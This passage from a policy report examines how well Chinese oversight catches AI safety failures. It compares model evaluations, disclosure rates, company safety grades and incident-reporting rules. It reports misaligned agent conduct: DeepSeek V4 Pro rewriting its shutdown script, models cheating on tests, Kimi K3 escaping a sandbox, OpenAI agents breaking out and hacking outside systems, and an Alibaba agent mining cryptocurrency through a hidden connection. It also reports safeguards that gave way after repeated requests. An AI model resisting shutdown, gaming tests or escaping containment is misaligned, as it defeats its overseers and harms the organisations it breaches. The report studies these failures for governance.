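CAISI reached this estimate with a method used to score exams, calculating each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so a gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

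The gap was much wider on tests whose questions CAISI or others had kept out of public view.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Shared with few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |
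| PortBench (translating programs) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of the three public tests but was more than 30 points behind on the two private ones. In DeepSeek's own report, which used different tests, V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known tests, or public questions may have ended up in the training data. The private tests may also happen to cover skills at which V4 Pro is weak.

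The same thing could happen with safety. A developer that trains a model on cases resembling a published shutdown test can get a good score without teaching the model to accept shutdown in general. Concordia says it checked its tests for this kind of contamination. Any regulator that adopts a loss-of-control test will have to do the same and will probably need to keep the questions secret.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking. It compared V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with older closed models and found the gap of four to seven months that Hedlin cites, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. V4 Pro was about as good on short tasks as a Claude model released five months earlier, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than a weaker Claude model that was seven months old.

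UK AISI also found that the open models' safeguards barely hindered its work. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The testers were professionals testing hacking skills, so the result is weak evidence about other subjects, but it is consistent with what FAR.AI found in May.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models on the same two tests. The first measured progress in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The second had the models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores for the first test.

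| Test | Leading American models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning flaws into attacks | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Step reached in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

In the first test, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so in an average of 20 out of 41 tasks. K3 completed the whole network attack in one out of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The simulated network was small and had no one defending it, so that one success doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

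A misaligned Kimi K3 would therefore be easier to contain than an equally misaligned American model, at least where hacking is concerned. But the results don't show that it is better behaved. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out attacks. The results also don't show that American safeguards are better, because the testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

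### Cheating by Chinese and American models

Fewer tests compare models' tendencies directly. The best available evidence concerns cheating, which is close to the case of an agent that deletes failing tests and reports success. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the British institute said in July that every model it had tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. It counted as cheating any action that was explicitly forbidden or outside the task's limits. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

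American models also cheat on more ordinary work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts agents through 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8% of runs. Gray Swan keeps its questions private, so developers can't easily train their models to pass.

Concordia found that V4 Pro similarly tended to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the American company Frontier Security found that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment built on the British institute's software and looked up the answers online.

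These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. They do show that models from outside China also cheat, so Chinese content training isn't necessary for cheating. In the worst escapes of summer 2026, American models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their tests and hacked real companies, though their greater ability may partly explain this.

### Can the results show what oversight did?

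A gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on a shutdown test could come from differences in size, training data or computing power rather than government oversight of their developers. A fair comparison would also need models of similar capability.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, makes the cause even harder to identify. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models. If a Chinese model was distilled from an American one, some of its behavior, good or bad, could come from a company that no Chinese regulator oversees.

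Comparing two versions of one company's model avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek's V4 Pro became substantially safer between April and August 2026, while the company remained under the same party-state. The guidelines on AI agents came out in May and Xi Jinping gave his speech about human control in July, so either might have encouraged the improvement. TC260 published its third framework in September, too late to have caused it.

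FAR.AI's criticism in May is at least as plausible a cause. DeepSeek may also have been responding to customers or learning from experience. The company made its model much safer in about four months without a binding rule on loss of control, which suggests that such a rule would be practical, at least for a developer of DeepSeek's skill. The improvement alone doesn't show whether officials had any part in it.

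The results count against the claim that content control makes models safe in general. DeepSeek is subject to the content rules, yet V4 Pro still interfered with shutdown and gave in to attackers. The rules may have improved other behaviour that these testers did not measure. The staff and methods that developers built up for censorship may also help with alignment, but not enough to make V4 Pro accept shutdown reliably.

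Outsiders also cannot test the models that companies use only in-house. If state pressure leads companies to rush such models into use, or to check them more carefully, the effect may not appear in any public result.

Timing also limits how much the tests can help correct problems. Concordia published its findings more than three months after the date in the August version's name, too late to recall any copies that people had already downloaded. Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026).

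The planned mandatory standard on agent safety would offer a better chance to measure the effect of oversight. If it required developers to show that their agents accept shutdown, a tester could run the same private shutdown test on Chinese and American models before and after it took effect. For example, if the share of tests in which Chinese models interfered with shutdown fell from 40% to 10%, while the American share fell from 30% to 25%, the Chinese models would have improved by 25 percentage points more.

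The standard would be a plausible cause of that difference if nothing else had changed for Chinese developers alone at the same time. The tester would have to start before the standard was published, because companies often begin to comply once they see a draft. The tester would also need to vary how realistic the cases looked. Otherwise, the 10% might measure how well Chinese developers had taught their models to recognise a shutdown test.

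## What Chinese developers disclose and promise

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, searched for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match results to 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The companies were the eight developers discussed so far and StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai.

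For the remaining 13 models, the developers had published something about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the model. A model might fall into this group if its developer had said only in general terms that it tests its products.

The count doesn't measure how much testing took place. Many of the 813 probably went through at least the content test for filing, but a company doesn't have to show those results to anyone except officials.

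SemiAnalysis also gave every release the same weight. If a company publishes one generation of a model in ten sizes and reports safety results only for the largest, its rate is 10%. Suppose 60 of the 857 releases were flagships and all 31 results were for flagships. The companies would then have published results for about half of the models that matter most, and the 3.6% figure would be misleading.

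The figure for results at launch is harder to explain away, because the nine companies published only nine in total in almost six years and surely launched more flagship models than that. A safety result also need not concern misalignment. A test of whether a chatbot insults people would count, so the number of Chinese models with a published result on deception or shutdown is probably well below 31.

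### Grades for Chinese and American companies

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figures don't show whether American companies do better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies from both countries. The institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which came last with an F.

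| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
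| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D- | D- | F |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, including a company's checks on models it uses in-house. Three American developers are well ahead of everyone else, but Meta and xAI got the same F for existential safety as the Chinese companies. Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, DeepSeek's overall grade has fallen from a D to an F and Zhipu's from a D to a D-, while Alibaba's has stayed at D-. OpenAI's and xAI's grades have also fallen.

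Some of the criteria suit Western companies. Five of the ten information-sharing criteria concern voluntary schemes: reporting to the G7, the European Union's code of practice, the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, a statement against building superintelligence, and FLI's own survey. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, and no criterion covers the domestic safety pledge that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Three of the four governance criteria concern whistleblowers.

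But these schemes explain little of the gap. On a scale where an A is 4 points and an F is 0, OpenAI averages 2.10 across the six areas and Zhipu 0.57. Leaving out information sharing lowers the averages to 1.98 and 0.48, which narrows the gap only from 1.53 points to 1.50.

How much a company publishes matters more to its grade. Under risk assessment, where the evidence comes mostly from the companies, OpenAI scores 2.3 points higher than Zhipu. Under current harms, where reviewers could also use outsiders' tests of the models, the gap is 0.3 points, and Zhipu and Alibaba score higher than Meta and xAI. Chinese developers may therefore do more safety work than their overall grades suggest. The comparison is imperfect because current harms also includes military work, for which reviewers criticised Anthropic, and watermarks on AI-generated content, where China's labelling rules may have helped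 Chinese developers.

FLI tried to be fair by giving the reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation in each area and by including Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, among them. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, which explains how a company will assess severe risks and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. FLI attributes their ratings largely to the rules they work under, so the reviewers apparently gave them some credit for Chinese regulation. But the reviewers also criticised companies that leave extreme risks entirely to the government, which FLI's recommendations call "complete passivity". Such a company takes only the precautions the government requires, and filing requires almost nothing on loss of control.

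In the index, FLI credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. FLI also found that Zhipu, the only Chinese company to answer the survey, had taken some measures against threats from models used in-house.

### The promises of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. The industry alliance that released them is part of CAICT, a state think tank, so a state body helped to organise them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes them as closely matching the Seoul commitments, in which developers from several countries promised to write frameworks for managing severe risks.

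The companies repeated the pledge at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, this time under CnAISDA, the network that represents China in international safety talks. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek was absent, and it is unclear whether it refused or simply didn't take part. It doesn't seem to have lost the state's goodwill by staying out, since state-owned companies bought shares in it the following year.

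The AI Frontiers article reports that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had yet fulfilled them, and it calls compliance elsewhere patchy. The domestic pledge is harder to check, because a company can test its models thoroughly without telling the public. Still, it is discouraging that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published a safety framework by June 2026, 18 months after signing it.

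FLI found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Outsiders could tell because the companies had published both the pledges and the later changes. DeepSeek has never published a framework, so outsiders can't check whether it has retreated from one.

### A framework without a company

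Chinese developers could have used the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published at the same conference in July 2025. It defines red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is getting close to a red line. For self-replication, a yellow line might be a model that can copy itself to another computer during a test, and the red line might be copies that run where nobody can delete them. A developer should add safeguards and limit who can use its model if the model crosses a yellow line, and stop if it crosses a red line.

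The laboratory and Concordia also used the framework to assess Chinese and foreign models. Their tests covered strategic deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI systems, as well as several kinds of misuse. The laboratory used software from Britain's AI Security Institute to run its tests. AI Frontiers calls this testing a significant step forward, since Chinese evaluators had done little on risks such as deception, but still considers Chinese work on alignment, safeguards and evaluation far less mature than American and British work.

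This research shows that a state-backed laboratory knew how to test for deception by the summer of 2025. It does not show that companies run such tests, and nothing obliged any developer to use the laboratory's methods. Research institutes can publish more papers on frontier safety while the companies that build the models publish as little as before.

### What changed in late 2026

Several developers became more open about safety in the second half of 2026, though mostly about misuse.

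ByteDance's step is the least clear. In August it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Douyin and Seed, ByteDance's model-building team. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team that had existed since 2023. Its reported duties are to find, generate and clean training data, set standards for it and check its quality. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department's work looks more like the content work that ByteDance already did than a new attempt to find out whether its models deceive people. Concordia AI also listed a new ByteDance safety department among the topics of its 15 October newsletter, but that may be a different unit.

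The same issue covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by cheating, for example by deleting failing tests. DeepSeek was therefore working on at least one central problem of misalignment.

Moonshot announced in October that it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent similarly limited the security training of Hy4, which it launched on 4 November, to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026).

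Tencent also promised a system card (a published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests), which it planned to release with the weights within days. This would improve on most Chinese releases, especially because two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, had tested Hy4 before launch. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) reports that Tencent assessed the model's biological abilities as well below high-risk thresholds. It also quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist, Vince Yao Shunyu, warning that AI will soon master biology and make bioweapons and new pandemics more likely.

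Tencent's launch announcement for Hy4 emphasizes safeguards related to hacking and biology. It also describes the model as entering the next stage of recursive self-improvement. Tencent had used Hy4, together with software called Hyra 2.0, to improve the systems that train smaller models with the same design. This is far from an AI redesigning itself without supervision, but if the card covers only misuse, readers will not learn whether Hy4 can be trusted to help build its successor.

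DeepSeek's commissioned assessment of V4 Pro went further by covering loss of control, including shutdown tests that the model often failed. The terms were good because DeepSeek gave up any veto and agreed on Concordia AI's payment in advance, whatever the outcome. A tester that hopes for more work still has a reason to be gentle with its client, but Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, published the embarrassing finding that a celebrated Chinese model rewrites its shutdown scripts. This is evidence that Chinese organisations don't conceal every serious failure.

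However, the assessment would not count as a result at launch under SemiAnalysis's method, because DeepSeek had released the upgraded model on 13 August (宋, 2026, *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model*). DeepSeek also does not have to commission a test of its next model.

### Why the companies changed

Chinese regulators are the most likely cause of the cuts to hacking skills. The commerce ministry had been discussing export limits with developers since the summer, and the consultancy Trivium China said Beijing was trying to balance competitiveness, security risk and controllability. On 16 October the ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot announced its changes eight days later, and Tencent launched Hy4 eleven days after that. Both companies probably began the technical work before the proposal, but the talks had given them reason to expect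 it.

Accidents abroad probably also contributed. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post, links the cuts to a series of hacking incidents. These two explanations overlap, because an incident at an American company can also lead Chinese officials to act.

Pressure from regulators is a weaker explanation for the public reports. CAICT's new tests for deception and loss of control gave companies a reason to test their models for both. But a developer that wanted only to satisfy officials could send them the results privately, as it does for filing. Publishing a system card makes more sense if the company also wants to reach customers, researchers or foreign governments.

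DeepSeek's assessment uses terms and categories similar to those in EU rules. Its title refers to "systemic risk", the EU's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its five risk areas closely match those singled out in the EU's code of practice. Concordia also advertises that the European AI Office chose it for a workshop on what outside evaluators should be required to do. Concordia designed the tests, so the resemblance may reflect its ambitions more than DeepSeek's. Still, European customers and regulators would find the report easier to use than a model's answers to questions about socialist values.

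American pressure is a less convincing explanation. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models through distillation, Lawfare reported. A company under threat of sanctions has reason to look responsible, but removing hacking skills doesn't address an accusation of copying.

Stock listings are the explanation that fits the facts worst. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong recently, but the clearest steps came from Tencent, which has been listed since 2004, and from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are still private. DeepSeek did take its first outside investors in 2026, and they may have asked for an independent test, but no public evidence shows that they did.

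Bad publicity could have influenced DeepSeek even without a new rule. FAR.AI criticized the company in May, FLI gave it a failing grade in July, and the SemiAnalysis figures appeared in October. Tencent had less criticism to answer, since FLI didn't grade it.

Baidu would be a useful test of these explanations because it depends mainly on customers in China. If it also starts publishing system cards, pressure from Beijing will look more important. If only companies with many foreign users publish them, the demand for openness is probably coming from abroad, and Chinese oversight explains less of the disclosure.

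## Whether bad news travels up the hierarchy

Beijing can stop a dangerous model only if someone reports the danger. The first person to notice is usually an engineer, whose report may have to go through a manager, the head of the company and a provincial office to reach the national internet regulator. If the engineer and each of the three intermediaries pass on such reports 80% of the time, the regulator hears about only 41% of the dangers that engineers notice.

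### An official with something to hide

Suppose an AI agent from a local start-up switches off its monitoring software and deletes patients' records at a hospital. A city official who gave the company a subsidy hears about it first. If the official reports the failure, superiors will blame whoever backed the company, and the official will lose 10 points of career prospects. If the official hides it, there is a 20% chance that superiors will find out, and the official would then lose 60 points, the same 10 plus 50 for the concealment. Otherwise the official loses nothing. Hiding the failure therefore loses the official 12 points on average, more than the 10 lost by reporting it, so the official reports it.

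Then a scandal in another city leads Beijing to double the penalty for failures. An official who reports a failure now loses 20 points, while one who hides it has a 20% chance of losing 70, an average loss of 14, so the official keeps quiet.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 10 | 20% of 60 = 12 | Report |
| Penalty for failure doubles | 20 | 20% of 70 = 14 | Hide |
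| It doubles, and so does the chance of discovery | 20 | 40% of 70 = 28 | Report |
| It doubles, but anyone who reports pays half | 10 | 20% of 70 = 14 | Report |

If *F* is the penalty for the failure, *C* the extra penalty for hiding it and *p* the chance of discovery, an official will report the failure when *F* is less than *p*(*F* + *C*). With a 20% chance of discovery, *C* has to be more than four times *F*. Superiors will struggle to maintain that ratio when the failure alone can end a career, because they can't then use dismissal as the extra penalty for hiding it.

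Harsher punishment may still prevent some failures, because it gives officials more reason to check a company before subsidising it. But superiors who see fewer reports can't tell whether there are fewer failures or officials are just reporting fewer of them.

The same calculation applies to a manager in California who fears investors. Countries differ mainly in the chance of discovery, which is higher where journalists, courts and rival politicians also look for failures.

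### Growth figures, accidents and smog

Researchers have found many signs that Chinese officials adjust what they report. The political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared provinces' reported economic growth with the growth in their electricity use, which attracts less political attention. Between 2000 and 2009, the gap was about one percentage point wider in years when a province changed its governor or party secretary, when careers were most at stake. Wallace controlled for industrial growth, income and the size of the service sector. A real increase in spending that uses little electricity could still explain part of the gap, but it would have to coincide with leadership changes across many provinces.

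Reported growth also clusters just above the official targets, according to Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable*. National leaders know about the problem. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told American diplomats that the growth figures for the province he ran were "man-made". He preferred to look at data on electricity, rail freight and bank loans.

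The distortion has limits. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* notes that China's official output figures are not radically higher than most unofficial estimates. Beijing can still learn roughly how fast a province is growing from a figure that is a percentage point too high, but it can't learn anything from an accident that nobody reports.

Deaths at work and on the roads are therefore a closer comparison. In 2004 the central government began giving provinces "death ceilings", limits on accidental deaths that officials had to stay under to be promoted. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported totals were just above the ceilings far less often than just below them. This suggests that some officials underreported deaths, since better safety alone would be very unlikely to produce such a sharp break at the limit.

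Air pollution offers the best evidence that Beijing can fix under-reporting by local officials. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. China also installed automatic monitors to replace readings that local staff could alter. The economists Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues found that reported levels of PM10, a common measure of small airborne particles, rose by 35% as soon as a city's monitoring became automatic, even though the air had not become dirtier.

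Regulators could look for something similar in AI, such as records of outgoing network traffic and computing use, which are harder for a manager to alter than a written account of how an agent behaved. If a cloud provider sent these records straight to a national regulator, officials might notice an agent copying itself even if its developer didn't report it. They would not be able to tell from the records that an agent was lying about its work, because lying takes no more computing power than telling the truth.

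### SARS and Covid-19

Twice in China, a local failure has spread before the central government acted. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that Beijing's hospitals were treating far more patients with the respiratory disease SARS than the health ministry admitted. On 20 April the leadership removed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339.

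The government then built an online system through which hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to the national disease control centre, bypassing the steps at which the news had been getting lost. But in December 2019, when doctors in Wuhan began to see patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia, local health officials kept the cases out of the system, The New York Times reported the following March. National health authorities first learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online. On 3 January 2020, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat.

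The central government then kept what it knew from the public. According to internal documents that the Associated Press obtained, national health officials told their provincial counterparts on 14 January that the situation was severe. The national officials did not publicly confirm human-to-human spread until 20 January.

These were separate failures, and an AI accident could involve only one of them. If a laboratory hides a dangerous agent from Beijing, nobody with the power to stop it knows about the danger. If Beijing knows but says nothing, it can still act against the laboratory, but a hospital in Brazil that downloaded the same model won't get a warning.

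An epidemic is also hard to hide for long. Wuhan's officials could delay the news for weeks, but sick people kept arriving at hospitals. An AI agent that deceives its developer may produce no visible victims until it is much more capable.

### Ways round the hierarchy

The party has sources of information besides the officials it wants to check. Citizens can petition higher levels of government and complain to city hotlines. Journalists at state media write confidential "internal reference" reports for leaders about problems they can't cover publicly. Censors leave a good deal of criticism of local officials online, which lets Beijing see where people are angry.

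Personal ties also help bad news travel up. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, used machine learning to generate plausible growth figures for provinces, then compared these with the reported figures to estimate falsification. They argue that formal and informal channels can substitute for each other. In other work, Wallace found that local officials with informal ties to higher leaders were less likely to falsify. Such officials can explain a bad year to a patron in private, so they have less need to disguise it in the statistics.

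AI founders with good political connections might pass on bad news in the same way. They could also use those connections to persuade an official that a failure was nothing to worry about.

Most of the other channels depend on people outside the hierarchy seeing the harm. Villagers can smell a polluted river and complain, but they would not know that an agent in a laboratory had rewritten its shutdown script. Only the laboratory's own staff could complain about that, and they may lose their jobs if they do. Many Chinese technology companies have party committees, which could give staff another route to the authorities, but nobody has shown that the committees pass on reports of this kind of technical failure.

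### What developers have to report

Zhang Linghan has said that China's frontier AI rules rely on researchers to tell the government about problems in time, and the country's ethics rules work in a similar way. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, institutions mostly review their own work, but outside experts must review high-risk projects, including some systems that make highly autonomous decisions. An expert who reviews a project at the start still depends on its staff to report what the model does later.

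A binding duty to report cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025). Most other companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office, which has one hour to pass the worst cases on to Beijing.

These deadlines are much shorter than those in the Western rules described in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025).

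| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's incident rules | Serious cybersecurity incident at critical infrastructure | 1 hour |
| China's incident rules | The same at most other companies | 4 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
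| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The Chinese rules also deal sensibly with the official's calculation in the example. Under the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (translated by CBL Translations), companies and responsible staff face heavier penalties if a late, incomplete or false report causes serious harm. Those who take proper precautions, respond well and report may get a reduced penalty or none. A company that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

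The regulator also runs a hotline, 12387, and encourages individuals to report major incidents. An engineer could therefore bypass their manager, the head of the company and perhaps the provincial authorities. However, the leniency clause protects staff only from the regulator, not from being fired by their employer.

The larger weakness is the definition of an incident. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) lists software defects and failures among the possible causes, so an agent's mistake could qualify even if nobody attacked the system. But the event has to harm networks, systems or data and have a negative effect on the country, society or economy. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* includes a leak of more than 100 million personal records and direct losses of over 100 million yuan among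 its examples of the most serious level. A laboratory that catches an agent switching off monitoring software, before the agent does any damage, would probably not have to report it.

California's law comes closer to covering misalignment. It gives large developers 15 days to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Because it covers deception, the law is more useful for finding out about misaligned agents than a rule that has a shorter deadline but leaves deception out.

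TC260's September 2025 emergency guide, written specifically for generative AI, separates incidents that need an immediate report from less serious ones that can go into routine reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security emergency response*. The guide is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues think regulators could build on China's reporting requirements to cover catastrophic risks.

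### Results without names

State bodies already know things about Chinese models that the public doesn't. CAICT's July 2025 test of coding models covered two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family, according to ChinAI, but CAICT didn't name the two it rated high risk. It also reported that harmful answers from one Chinese reasoning model, again unnamed, rose by 200% when attackers tried to provoke them.

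The ministry can presumably find out the names, so anonymity hides them from customers more than from the state. It may even help the state learn more, because companies choose whether to take part in CAICT's tests, and fewer would volunteer if newspapers could report a bad result under their name.

But the bargain works only if someone acts on what CAICT learns. Beijing has no evaluator with clear authority, so it is uncertain who would order a company to fix a high-risk model.

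American officials also restrict what the public can read. Asia Society notes that in June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations. CAISI and its British counterpart still published preliminary findings on Kimi K3 the following month.

Chinese researchers do sometimes publish bad news about a named Chinese model. A group at Peking University found that a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek R1 reason endlessly. The fault was embarrassing for a celebrated model, but it was probably easier to publish because it had no political content and did not make any official look bad.

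### Incidents at Alibaba and OpenAI

At least one serious incident at a Chinese developer is public. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that an Alibaba agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's AI chips to mine cryptocurrency. Its task authorised neither action. This is clearly misalignment, and it closely resembles the common fear that an AI will acquire resources for itself.

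The account comes from a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, apparently the team that built the agent. If so, Alibaba's own researchers described the failure publicly though no rule required them to, which is some evidence that Chinese laboratories don't hide all such failures. But a research paper is a poor warning because it usually appears long after the event, and only if the team decides the failure is worth reporting.

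DeepSeek has been less specific. Thorbecke quotes a recent paper, co-authored by the company's founder, that calls agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". This is a useful warning about agents in general, but it doesn't report a specific incident.

OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, Fortune reported. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have released anything comparable. But OpenAI's record also shows how bad news can stall inside a private company.

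OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through a flaw in a test environment on 26 May 2026, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026). One of the company's teams noticed problematic behaviour "as early as late May" and raised it internally, but OpenAI didn't respond adequately. Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and during that week they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July, according to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026).

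The company took about seven weeks to act on the news, and the public learned of it two days later. No party secretary caused the delay. The team that noticed the problem may have lacked the authority to stop the work, or managers may have thought it minor, and either could happen just as easily at a company in Hangzhou or Beijing.

The biggest difference in the American case is that Hugging Face and METR, an independent evaluator, each published their own account afterwards. They disagree about the agents' motives. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers so that they could cheat, while METR found that most had joined out of curiosity about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most already had the right answer but wrongly believed they would also be graded on their method. Outsiders can compare these accounts, whereas for ROME they have to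 rely mainly on the developer's.

Publishing many cases also doesn't guarantee that the people affected hear in time. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A Chinese company that followed the four-hour rule would have told its government about a serious breach of a Chinese portal far sooner. But that rule covers networks in China, so a foreign victim might have waited at least as long as Australia did.

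The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September might eventually help, but Thorbecke points out that such channels have failed before. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and Beijing declined the call.

### What silence can show

Chinese developers publish few incident reports, and outsiders cannot tell why. The developers may have few incidents to report because their agents are less capable than the best American ones. They may report incidents to the authorities privately, or managers may bury the reports before any official sees them.

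Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a laboratory has or hasn't had a serious incident this year. If the laboratory would publish only 10% of such incidents, its silence should lower the observer's estimate only slightly, from 50% to 47%. If it would publish 80% of them, silence should lower the estimate to 17%. Nobody outside knows the publication rate for Chinese developers, but it is likely to be closer to 10%, given how seldom they publish safety results of any kind, so an observer can infer little from their silence.

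Reports of private tests call for the same caution. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* includes one author's personal guess that there is less than a one-in-five chance that DeepSeek runs such tests to the best current standard. The author made that guess before DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro, which covered both self-replication and hacking. The assessment makes it more believable that DeepSeek takes these risks seriously, but it can't show what the company was doing a year earlier.

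Counting published incidents would also rank developers in the wrong order if the more honest ones published more. OpenAI's 19 cases partly reflect how many agents it runs and how closely it watches them. A company that keeps no records of what its agents do would have no incidents to publish, even if its agents misbehaved.

The CAC could require developers to report each time an agent disables its monitoring or resists shutdown, even if no damage follows, and promise not to punish those who report promptly. Zhang and colleagues recommend investigating failures without blame because people close to an accident are more candid when they don't expect punishment. The CAC could then publish a yearly total without naming any company. V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant tests, so a total of zero would probably mean that incidents were going unreported.

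## What earlier Chinese technology scandals show

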